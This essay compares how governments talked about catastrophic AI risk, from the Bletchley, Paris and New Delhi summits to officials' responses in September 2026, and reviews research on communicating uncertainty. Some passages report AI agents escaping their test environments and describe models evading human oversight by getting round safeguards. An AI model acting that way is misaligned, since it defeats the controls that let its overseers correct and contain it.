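Of the speakers at these meetings, Vice-President Vance (2025) was the most open about changing the subject. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he told the delegates that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that he was there to talk about AI opportunity. He said that American AI would remain the world's best, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it would help workers instead of replacing them. He also said the future would not be won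 "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power stations and chip factories.

Vance was suspicious of companies that asked for safety rules because they were often the ones already ahead, and might want the rules to keep rivals out. He used "risk" in three places. Governments were too "risk averse", small firms were "risking massive fines" under European privacy law, and innovators had to be free to take "the risks necessary to advance the ball". In all three the danger came from caution or regulation, and in the last one taking risks was a virtue. He did speak of dangers from AI, but they came from authoritarian governments that used it for spying and propaganda. Near the end he allowed that not all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters". Opportunity framing works this way, by shifting attention from safety concerns without rejecting them. He did not deny the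 risk of catastrophe, but his audience would not have learned what he thought of it.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan came out a month before the Paris summit. Its author, Matt Clifford, had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit and prepared its statement on AI's dangers. In a written statement that appears in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the plan would create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, and added that "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents."

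The statement was about Kyle's decision to rename the AI Safety Institute, which he had announced in Munich on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech. The headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, presented the decision as a retreat. The timing encouraged that interpretation, as did the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the new name together with a deal to bring Anthropic's models into public services. But the press release also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and excludes bias and freedom of speech from its work.

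The institute, then, kept its work on misuse that could cause mass death. Whether it kept its work on loss of control is less clear, because the press release does not mention it. But ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, citing the international report that Bengio chaired, and told her that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government did not yet know how large those risks were but could not ignore them. This comes closer to stating uncertainty than most of what ministers have said, though it gives no likelihood. Meyer's headline was right about the word but mostly wrong about what the institute would do. The institute's later tests of frontier models, which Narayan quoted to Parliament in 2026, also suggest that it had not stopped looking for serious danger.

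### The case for the change

Supporters of the newer texts can point first to their wider range of signatories. The New Delhi declaration has the support of 87 countries, the EU and a UN development fund. Twelve of the countries are African, compared with three at Bletchley. The list includes Bangladesh, Mozambique and Nepal, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A rule or standard for AI would work better if all these governments eventually accepted it, and most of them took no part in the 2023 discussions.

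Most countries also had different needs from the few that host or test frontier AI. A health ministry without reliable electricity or trained staff can do little about the alignment of American models, but it has a lot to lose from missing out on AI. Affordable computing and training are useful to it now. The 2023 focus on risk suited those few countries but offered the others little they could use.

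Another argument is that the Bletchley summit exaggerated the risks. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism (2026)*, an article on the New Delhi summit, welcomed a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety. The Chamber's members would gain from lighter regulation, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it. In early 2025, after fifteen months of summits with no catastrophe or serious escape, a sensible person could decide that governments had spent enough time on the subject.

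The argument about participation is the strongest of these, but it justifies adding subjects rather than dropping one. The Bletchley declaration already covered development, digital divides and food security. The Seoul ministers' statement had separate sections on innovation and inclusivity, and still described how a model might evade its overseers. It is also not clear that the new signatories forced the change. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text, as did the EU. They could have asked to keep one sentence on catastrophic risk. The 87 governments might never have agreed on it, but the final text is nearly identical to a draft that already lacked the sentence, so there is no sign that they tried.

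The complaint about "theoretical hazards" has held up less well. Five months after the New Delhi summit, OpenAI's agents got past the limits of their tests. This fell short of a catastrophe, but it was recognisably the hazard that ministers in Seoul had described, evading human oversight by getting round safeguards, and that hazard was no longer theoretical. Those who thought Bletchley exaggerated the chance of extinction may still be right.

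### Promises without an answer

Critics object more to the neglect of earlier commitments than to the optimism. Shamir and Khullar, analysts at RAND Europe, a research organisation that advises governments, noted in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025) that frontier AI was mostly absent from the 2025 summit even though the G7 had pioneered the code of conduct. They thought the members were well placed to do joint research on dangerous capabilities and share intelligence about AI-enabled attacks without giving up a competitive advantage. They did not oppose wider adoption of AI, but feared that governments pursuing it separately would miss the chance to work together on making the technology safe.

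The thresholds are the clearest case. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries planned to identify the point at which frontier AI would pose a severe risk, and named the French summit as the occasion for proposals. The Paris statement contains none and does not explain why, and the New Delhi statement does not return to the matter. The Seoul wording was only an "ambition", and officials may have continued the work in private, but readers of the later texts cannot tell whether governments found the task impossible, decided it was unnecessary or lost interest. Any of these would have been an acceptable explanation. Bengio and colleagues later found thresholds hard to set, so it might have been useful to know if governments had tried and failed to agree.

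The scientific work that governments agreed on at Bletchley and Seoul did go ahead. In Seoul the ministers looked forward to the final version of the scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit, and Bengio and colleagues delivered it in time, then published another edition in 2026. The institutes that test models also kept working. But the summit texts dropped the political part, in which ministers would have said how much danger was too much. In 2026 it is easier than in 2023 to find out what scientists think of catastrophic AI risk, but harder to find out from the summits what governments think of it.

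### The wording and the reasons for it

The texts show that the wording changed at both the summits and the G7, but not why. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

The host country has a lot of influence over a summit's agenda. Britain held a "safety" summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, and each name indicated the agenda in advance. The host's influence explains much of the difference between one summit and the next, but not why the G7 moved in the same direction under Canada.

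The change of American government probably mattered a good deal, especially for any text that needed US agreement. Most people explain the shift this way because Vance delivered his speech three weeks after Trump returned to office. But the French had dropped "safety" from their summit's name before Vance spoke, the United States did not sign the Paris statement, and Trump attended the G7 summit with the most commitments on risk. Shamir and Khullar suggested that the speed of AI progress was perhaps itself responsible, because governments that saw how much the models could do began to compete for the proceeds. This would mean, oddly, that governments talk less about the danger as the systems become more powerful. The pressure for growth makes that plausible, but it is not evidence that governments acted for that reason.

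Governments may also have thought summits were the wrong place to discuss catastrophic risk once they had institutes to test models and a scientific report to assess the evidence. Kyle's letter supports this explanation for Britain, where a minister could promote opportunity in one document and take loss of control seriously in another. If so, a government's summit language is a poor guide to its policy. This does not explain why so many governments were content to endorse a declaration that does not even mention this other work on risk.

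The texts do not show that the governments came to think catastrophe less likely. Nothing in the Paris or New Delhi statements contradicts the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about catastrophic harm. The UK government still lists all the declaration's original signatories, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. On paper, then, 27 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text, and the EU, also hold that AI could do catastrophic harm.

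## Six answers to the same warning, September 2026

Governments' positions can be compared more closely in September 2026 than at the summits, because each government answered in its own words. Within days of Coxon's resignation on 8 September, reporters on both sides of the Atlantic asked officials about his warning. Leaders with speeches already scheduled had to decide whether to mention it. The responses ranged from flat denial in Washington to a call for slower development from the European Commission, and hardly anyone said how likely a catastrophe was.

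### The United States

On 10 September, as President Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. Constantin reports that Trump did worry about losing the AI race, because then "we're going to be put in a very bad position". He put the American lead over China at about a year. Taken alone, his answer described only his state of mind, and people can be unconcerned about something they know little about.

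Three days later, a reporter asked Trump at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the day before. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By saying "won't", he gave about as firm a likelihood as an official can. He also said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but named none.

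That concession lasted less than a night. In a series of posts on 14 September, Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

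This is outright denial, though it is hard to reconcile with some of his other claims. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thought an AI company could do something bad. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but people usually find a warning more believable when the person giving it could lose money by doing so. Vance had argued the opposite in Paris, that leading firms wanted regulation because it would protect them from rivals.

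Trump promised no action on extinction risk. By 25 September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this even with the position of China's leader.

### Canada and Ireland

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, answered twice, a week apart. On 9 September he spoke to reporters about Coxon's resignation while in Edmonton to launch a $13 million AI literacy course. He said that such warnings weren't new, that there were "real concerns" about AI, and that both regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). The regulatory solutions he named were privacy legislation and a new regulator that would hold big companies to account. A privacy regulator may be a good idea, but it is hard to see how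 it would prevent the deaths Coxon was talking about, so this was a deflection. For technical solutions he mentioned Bengio's work on safe AI, which was at least relevant.

Solomon's claim that solutions exist is stronger than it sounds, because Hubinger had just written that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Either Solomon knew of a solution that Hubinger didn't, or he was talking about other dangers.

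On 16 September, at a conference in Montreal, he was asked directly whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, and The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) notes that he did not answer directly. He repeated that the warnings weren't new, but this time added that he did not mean to discount their seriousness. He called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" and cited the $50 million that the national AI strategy had given Canada's AI Safety Institute.

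The same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI developed by Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero. LawZero is working on Scientist AI, a new form of AI meant to be trustworthy and safe by design. The size of the investment is some evidence that he thinks the danger is real, but not proof, because he might also be backing a famous Canadian scientist whose product could sell.

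In Ireland, Peter Burke, a Fine Gael minister, responded on 11 September to the warning that AI could "kill all humans". *Minister says AI risks will be assessed* (Burne, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that the risks must be assessed. The headline has "will" and the summary has "must", so it is unclear whether he was promising an assessment or only recommending one. Calling for an assessment is safe for a minister because it doesn't commit him to a view on whether the danger is real. It is also a reasonable response from someone who had heard the claim three days earlier. AI was one of several issues he dealt with that day, and in the same article he called on the head of Ryanair to apologise for remarks about airlines.

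The Irish government's later statements were mostly about work. On 9 October Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, said she had "a very different view than President Trump" and was "cautiously optimistic", but worried about jobs, according to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026). Five days later the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, announced a forum on AI in the workplace and urged the technology's critics to focus on its positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). This opportunity framing leaves unclear whether Burke's assessment took place.

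### Britain

Fortune asked Kanishka Narayan about Coxon's claim at the Labour Party conference in Liverpool, and Ahmed published his answer on 28 September. Narayan said that people have to take it seriously when those working in the labs say they are very worried. "You have to harden and build your defenses," he added. "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient." His remark about testing was striking because testing was the main thing his government did about frontier AI.

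He then ranked the risks, which he had not done when MPs asked him about existential threats in May. He said he was much more focused on cybersecurity. He was also concerned about AI tools increasing "biochemical risk" and about models going beyond what people have asked them to do. He thought the "logical loops you have to jump through" to get to extinction were "quite significant and severe". He gave no number or time frame, but his answer made clear that he considered extinction remote. Reporters could also challenge that view. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment for a second time, and a reporter could have asked how many steps towards extinction remained.

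Narayan's list of more pressing worries included biochemical danger, and an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people. That same weekend Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, had said that AI in the wrong hands could cause a billion deaths. Because Coxon's warning was about AI killing everyone, officials could reject that outcome without addressing others nearly as extreme. Narayan did better than most, since he raised the biochemical danger without prompting.

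He wanted Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, to convene the group's members and help write a set of principles for AI. Ahmed also reports that the White House had told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global regulation, so the plan already faced an obstacle.

### The European Commission and China

By 11 September the EU had called for global rules ahead of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to Constantin. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reports that on 14 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU favoured innovation, but that to operate there companies had to prove their services were safe for citizens. Regnier's statement came closer to a threshold than anything else officials said that month, because it put the burden of proof on the companies.

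Two days later, in her annual State of the Union speech, Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI could enable hacking on a scale nobody had thought possible and that self-improving models posed growing dangers. According to her, the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on such models, and she argued, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*).

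Von der Leyen's argument rests on the companies' authority, much as Sunak's rested on the experts' in 2023. One objection is that the companies have their own interests, and Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" almost wholesale. The promised action also starts with the industry. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official summary of the speech, lists a meeting of the main frontier labs to discuss how Europe can support their own pacing efforts, and further work with partner countries on model evaluation and early warning. In the summary, she calls herself "an optimist" who thinks Europe will never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing its risks.

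She described how AI could cause a catastrophe and some action in response, but did not say how likely a catastrophe was. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called her "unusually direct". But he said she had not set clear red lines or explained what Europe would do if a company could not show that its system would remain under meaningful human control.

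Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes the full sentence from a text that the Chinese Communist Party published. Xi did not mention extinction. He was stating a goal, which someone could do whether they thought loss of control was likely or almost impossible.

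The next day the White House announced that the two countries had set up a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a follow-up in November. They had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Coxon had used the same term for what he feared, and Trump had called that fear a hoax ten days earlier.

### How comparable the answers are

| Government | Speaker and date | Prompt | Words | Kind of response | Action promised |
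|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump, 10 September | Question about extinction | "No, I don't have any" | Denial | None |
| Ireland | Burke, 11 September | Warning that AI could "kill all humans" | Risks must be assessed (paraphrase) | Vague | Possibly an assessment |
| Canada | Solomon, 16 September | Question about existential risk | "We take all the risks seriously" | Vague | Up to $300 million with Germany for safe AI |
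| European Commission | Von der Leyen, 16 September | Annual speech | "then we should be too" | Warning without a likelihood | Meeting with the frontier labs |
| China | Xi, 24 September | Summit remarks | "always under human control" | Statement of a goal | Talks with the United States |
| Britain | Narayan, 28 September | Question about Coxon's claim | "harden and build your defenses" | Ranking of risks, extinction remote | G20 principles |

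The officials spoke in different settings. Trump, Solomon and Narayan had to respond to a reporter or an audience, while von der Leyen and Xi chose their words in advance and nobody could ask them a follow-up. If Solomon had given a speech that week and von der Leyen had taken questions in Edmonton, Canada might look frank and the Commission vague.

The six are also governments whose officials said something that journalists thought worth reporting. This leaves out the most reticent governments, which said nothing after 8 September, so an explanation that works for these six might not work for the rest.

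The dates of the answers also matter, because Solomon's first answer, Trump's and Burke's all came before 12 September, when Amodei called for slower development and the heads of other leading companies agreed. Everyone who spoke later knew that the industry's leaders wanted limits, which made caution more respectable. Von der Leyen and Narayan both cited the worries of people in the labs. Solomon's two answers are the best evidence of this effect, since Canada's companies, institutions and electoral calendar did not change between them. In the second he welcomed regulation more warmly, though he was no clearer about the risk. Trump's tone hardened over the same few days, so the same news moved the two politicians in different directions.

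### Five possible explanations

Some differences between the governments could explain the differences between their answers.

| Government | Leading AI companies at home | Competes for the lead | Public body that tests models | Who answered | Election near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | President | Yes, November 2026 |
| China | Yes | Yes | Unclear from outside | President | No competitive elections |
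| Britain | Google DeepMind, American-owned | No | Yes | AI minister | No |
| Canada | No | No | Yes | AI minister | No |
| European Commission | No | No longer at the frontier | Yes | President | No |
| Ireland | No | No | Relies largely on the EU's | Another minister | No |

The United States played down the danger, as one would expect of a government that has leading AI companies at home and so has the most to lose from a panic. China has such companies too, but it didn't play down the danger. Even the American case is odd, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits. Trump's support came from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips. On 14 September Trump phoned Huang during a podcast interview, and with the call on speaker they agreed that there was too much alarmism. That morning AI-related shares had slipped because investors thought companies might build fewer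 data centres. If commercial interests influenced Trump, they were probably those of the people building data centres, not of the labs.

The Commission raises a different problem for this explanation. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts consulted by the office said frontier development is concentrated overseas and other models are an imperfect substitute. That dependence should have made the Commission cautious. In June, when American export controls took Anthropic's models away from European users, Regnier complained mildly that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). Three months later von der Leyen was much more outspoken, but by then the companies wanted to slow down, so she could agree with them in public and offend only the White House.

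Trump gave competition with China as his reason, so it is the obvious explanation for his answer. It also fits von der Leyen's speech. In 2025 she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence, but now she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. A government that has stopped trying to lead has little to lose by calling for a slowdown. China again does not fit, since it is competing and Xi spoke of human control. Perhaps a country that is a year behind would talk about caution because it would gain if the leading country slowed down. But if the same rivalry can explain both Trump's words and Xi's, it can explain almost anything. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a more modest claim to ABC News, that the value both countries place on AI for competition makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

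This explanation can't be separated from the previous one with only these six cases, because the two governments that compete for the lead are also the two with leading companies of their own.

Officials who have a body that tests models should have something definite to say. Britain fits this best, since Narayan named particular dangers and ranked them, and the AI Security Institute had been studying most of them for three years. The Commission fits reasonably well. Its AI Office had 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and from August 2026 it could require companies to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. That power gave Regnier's demand for proof some legal force, though access to a model does not by itself prove that the model is safe.

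The United States and Canada do not fit the pattern. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models, but the US president called the danger a hoax. Canada has an institute too, but when someone asked Solomon what he believed, he cited its $50 million instead of answering. An institute can help a minister form an opinion, but the minister can also cite it to avoid stating one.

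The job of the person answering may matter more. The ministers for AI, Solomon and Narayan, have to promote the technology as well as guard against it, and Solomon spoke about Coxon's warning at the launch of a course that encourages Canadians to use AI. Presidents and prime ministers can take a position without clearing it with anyone. Trump and von der Leyen took the clearest positions of the six, on opposite sides, and Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in the same month that the frontier labs were a "multiplier of risk". But Xi, who had more freedom than any of them, only stated a principle, and Narayan, an AI minister, said more about extinction than von der Leyen did. The effect of the job is also hard to separate from the effect of the occasion, because leaders give big speeches while ministers take questions in corridors.

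If the theories of vagueness are right, the government closest to an election should give the vaguest answer. Of the six countries, only the United States had a national vote that autumn, and its president gave the bluntest answer. Trump was not on the ballot himself, which might have freed him to be blunt. His opponents thought the subject could win votes, and Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety and on jobs. Canada, Britain and Ireland had all held general elections in 2024 or 2025, yet two of their three ministers were vague. An approaching election may make politicians take sides on AI once the public has noticed the issue, but one country is too little evidence to tell.

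The comparison also depends heavily on Trump. The other officials all accepted that AI carries serious risks or needs to stay under control, though none gave a probability. Their five governments differ in wealth, size, political system and dependence on American companies, but their answers differed fairly little. The United States may have stood apart less because of its companies or its rivalry with China than because of who was president. Under Joe Biden it also had leading companies and competed with China, yet it signed the Bletchley declaration.

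### Disagreement inside governments

"The American answer" is a simplification. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, sided with Trump. At a defence conference in Washington, he described the extinction warnings as a fear of data centres and of change, wrapped up in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). He did not deny that there was danger, but he thought competition between companies, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government would be enough to reduce the risks.

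Michael also had a quarrel with Anthropic, the company the warnings came from. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. By his account, the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. He could still be right about extinction, but the quarrel makes him a poor judge of Anthropic's staff.

Leading Republicans in Congress disagreed with both men. While Michael was dismissing the warnings, Senators Cruz and Thune were working on their safety bill. On the day of Trump's remarks in Doonbeg, reports quoted the House speaker, Mike Johnson, as wanting "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". He wanted one big meeting of industry leaders but said nobody needed to panic. He had discussed this with Trump. Kevin Hassett, who runs the White House's National Economic Council, expected officials to meet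 that week to discuss next steps. On Monday morning Trump posted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

A foreign government trying to learn the American position that weekend could have reached different conclusions depending on whether it relied on Trump, Johnson or Hassett. Trump had the most authority, but he had changed his emphasis within a day. Johnson controlled what the House would vote on. The officials who had restricted Anthropic's models in June were still in their posts, regardless of how the president described the danger.

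Differences elsewhere were smaller and may not have been disagreements. Prime Minister Burnham's "multiplier of risk" sounded more alarmed than the minister Narayan's "logical loops" a few days later, but Burnham was talking about risk in general and Narayan about extinction. In Ireland, Smyth distanced herself from Trump in an interview, and within a week her prime minister was asking critics to focus on the positives.

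## What research finds about hedged and plain warnings

Officials who say little about catastrophic AI risk can defend this as responsible. They can argue that people stop trusting anyone who admits to being unsure, so it may be better to wait for firm evidence, or that a plain warning would cause panic and may do more harm than good. Researchers have studied whether people react in these ways to information about vaccines, official statistics and disasters, and a few have also tested warnings about AI.

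### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether people trust a number less when told it might be wrong. In their first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others saw the same figure with a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust in the figure and in the report's writers from 1 to 7.

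| Message | Trust in the figure | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat lowered trust in the figure by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The range had no statistically significant effect on either.

Three more online experiments gave similar results for trust in the figure, and caveats did not significantly lower trust in the source in any of them. When the results of all four experiments were pooled, a verbal caveat lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. A range lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. One of the experiments used migration statistics, about which British people disagree strongly. Participants who disliked immigration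 trusted the official figures less, but they did not react differently to the caveats.

The researchers also persuaded BBC News to show readers different versions of a live article about unemployment. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who had seen a range trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as those who had not. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Seeing a range may have slightly reduced their trust in the number, but it did not affect their trust in its source.

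Some loss of trust in the figure is reasonable, since people ought to rely less on a number they know is uncertain. Officials worry more about losing trust in themselves, which hardly happened in these experiments. Openness never significantly raised trust either, so officials have little reason to expect frankness to increase trust in them. Individual reactions also differ from the average. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of the opposite.

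Ministers would find these results hard to apply to AI, because the easiest way to admit uncertainty is to give a range, and nobody can calculate one for an AI catastrophe the way statisticians do for unemployment. An honest range might be as wide as Hinton's, from 1% to 99%. Width may matter less than one would expect. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and trust in the figure barely changed, but every number in that range was still a fall in unemployment.

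A minister could instead quote the spread of experts' estimates, but that would tell the public that experts disagree, which seems to be the most damaging kind of uncertainty to admit. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, reviewed earlier research and found that people react worst when experts contradict one another. They often don't mind uncertainty that comes from a shortage of data or from the randomness of the future. AI involves all three kinds. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present facts, and they caution that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. An official would therefore probably lose more trust by admitting uncertainty about AI than by admitting it about unemployment, though nobody has measured how much more.

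The amount of doubt an official expresses should also match the evidence. In 2025 the American public health agency, the CDC, changed its information on vaccines and autism from stating that there was no link to emphasising that one could not be ruled out. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old version, the new version or neither. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less. The effect did not depend on their politics, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation*.

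Most scientists agree that vaccines don't cause autism, so the CDC's new wording exaggerated the doubt. AI experts disagree about catastrophe, so an official can report their disagreement without exaggerating. But calling the whole subject unknowable would exaggerate the doubt, because researchers know a fair amount about what the models can already do. Narayan avoided that exaggeration in September, when he told MPs about a measured trend in the models' hacking ability.

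### Vague reassurance and later bad news

Vague reassurance is often the alternative to admitting uncertainty. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested how well it works in experiments with more than 13,000 participants, half American and half Danish, who read descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions gave specific facts, good or bad, such as that the vaccine was less effective than a flu vaccine. Others said only that it was "sufficiently effective" or that its side effects were "acceptable".

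People who read specific bad news about the vaccine were less willing to have it. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, vague reassurance also lowered acceptance, and it reduced trust in the health authorities and encouraged conspiracy theories. Openness about the vaccine's faults increased trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that the bad news reduced willingness barely more than the vagueness did.

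Petersen argued that the hesitancy that comes from openness is "reason-based", so the authorities can still persuade people. This argument works if the vaccine is worth having. An official who wants people to adopt AI faces a similar trade-off, because frankness about the dangers would probably make some of them hesitate. Hesitation over a good vaccine leads to deaths, but nobody knows whether hesitation over AI would be a mistake, so it is less clear that the government should treat it as a harm. A government that presents AI mainly as an opportunity has already judged that it is one, whether or not it has said so.

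In September, Solomon said that solutions to the dangers of AI exist, which is the sort of reassurance Petersen and colleagues tested. They did not test remarks such as "We take all the risks seriously", which are vague but not especially comforting and might do less harm.

Petersen and colleagues measured reactions to a single message, but officials also have to consider what happens if their message turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective and that there might be things the government didn't know yet. Participants then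 imagined finding research a week later that put the figure nearer 40%.

The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so hedging had not reduced trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups but fell further among those who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The hedged announcement had also been wrong, since 40% was outside its range, but people were apparently more forgiving of someone who had told them how little the government knew.

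Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger version with 2,165 British adults that December. They gave participants a vaccine's estimated effectiveness, or its rate of serious side effects, with or without a range. Stating a range did not make participants less willing to have the vaccine. Some also read why the estimate could not be exact, which made them rate the vaccine slightly less safe. Later in the questionnaire, everyone received worse figures, at the edge of the original range. Those who had seen a range for effectiveness were now more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the single, over-optimistic number. The results for side effects pointed the same way but were not quite statistically significant. The paper's title refers to "long-term benefits", but participants saw the worse figures only minutes after the original ones, whereas British ministers who gave assurances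 about beef during the BSE epidemic faced the consequences for years.

These results suggest that the official in the earlier example had a fourth option besides warning, reassurance and silence, which was to give a rough judgement and say how unsure it was. In a study that Batteux and colleagues describe, people learned that a terrorist attack had happened and then saw what forecasters had predicted. They blamed the forecasters less if the forecasts had acknowledged uncertainty. An official who had said "Unlikely, but we could be wrong" might therefore be blamed less after an AI disaster than one who had reassured everybody.

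However, Batteux and colleagues and Stedtnitz and colleagues tested only news that was worse than people had expected. An official who warns about AI is more likely to have the opposite problem, because at Hinton's estimate of 10%, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe will not happen. That would not show that the warning was wrong, but voters might think it did. Neither experiment tested whether they would forgive a hedged false alarm more readily than a confident one.

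### Whether people panic

Panic is harder to test in a laboratory, so sociologists have studied how people behave in real disasters. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) draws on about fifty years of this research. Panic, in the usual sense, means fear so great that people act recklessly, and often selfishly, to save themselves. Survivors of fires, earthquakes and bombing raids often report terror, but they rarely panic in this sense, and most help the people next to them. E. L. Quarantelli, who helped found the leading research centre on disasters, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of anything resembling panic.

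A fire at a Kentucky supper club in 1977 killed 165 people. Most customers lined up calmly at two side exits when staff told them to leave. Some people screamed and pushed once smoke and flames reached the room, but Clarke doubts that panic caused any of the deaths. More people would have escaped if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner.

The evidence has gaps. Nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how rare panic is. Clarke mentions occasional stampedes at football matches, and in another paper, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003), says only that panic is "quite rare at least in the United States". The people in these studies could also see the danger and help their neighbours, whereas someone who hears a prime minister talk about AI on the evening news has no visible danger to flee and nobody to rescue.

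Ministers might more sensibly fear a financial panic. In the run-up to 2000, many people expected computers to fail at midnight, and Alan Greenspan, who ran America's central bank, worried that savers would empty their accounts. Selling AI shares, as some investors did in September 2026, is a decision about prices and may be rational, but it can still cause problems for a finance minister. Little disaster research covers these financial reactions.

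Fear of panic has caused trouble. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the power company kept the public, and even government officials, in the dark about how bad things were. Its representatives hoped to "ease the level of panic and concern". In a later example from Clarke, the American army promised that destroying its chemical weapons could not release any of them. After mustard gas and sarin were released, the army assured people that they had not been in danger, and researchers in Arizona found that many people no longer trusted its promises. If there were a serious leak, they might not believe the warning.

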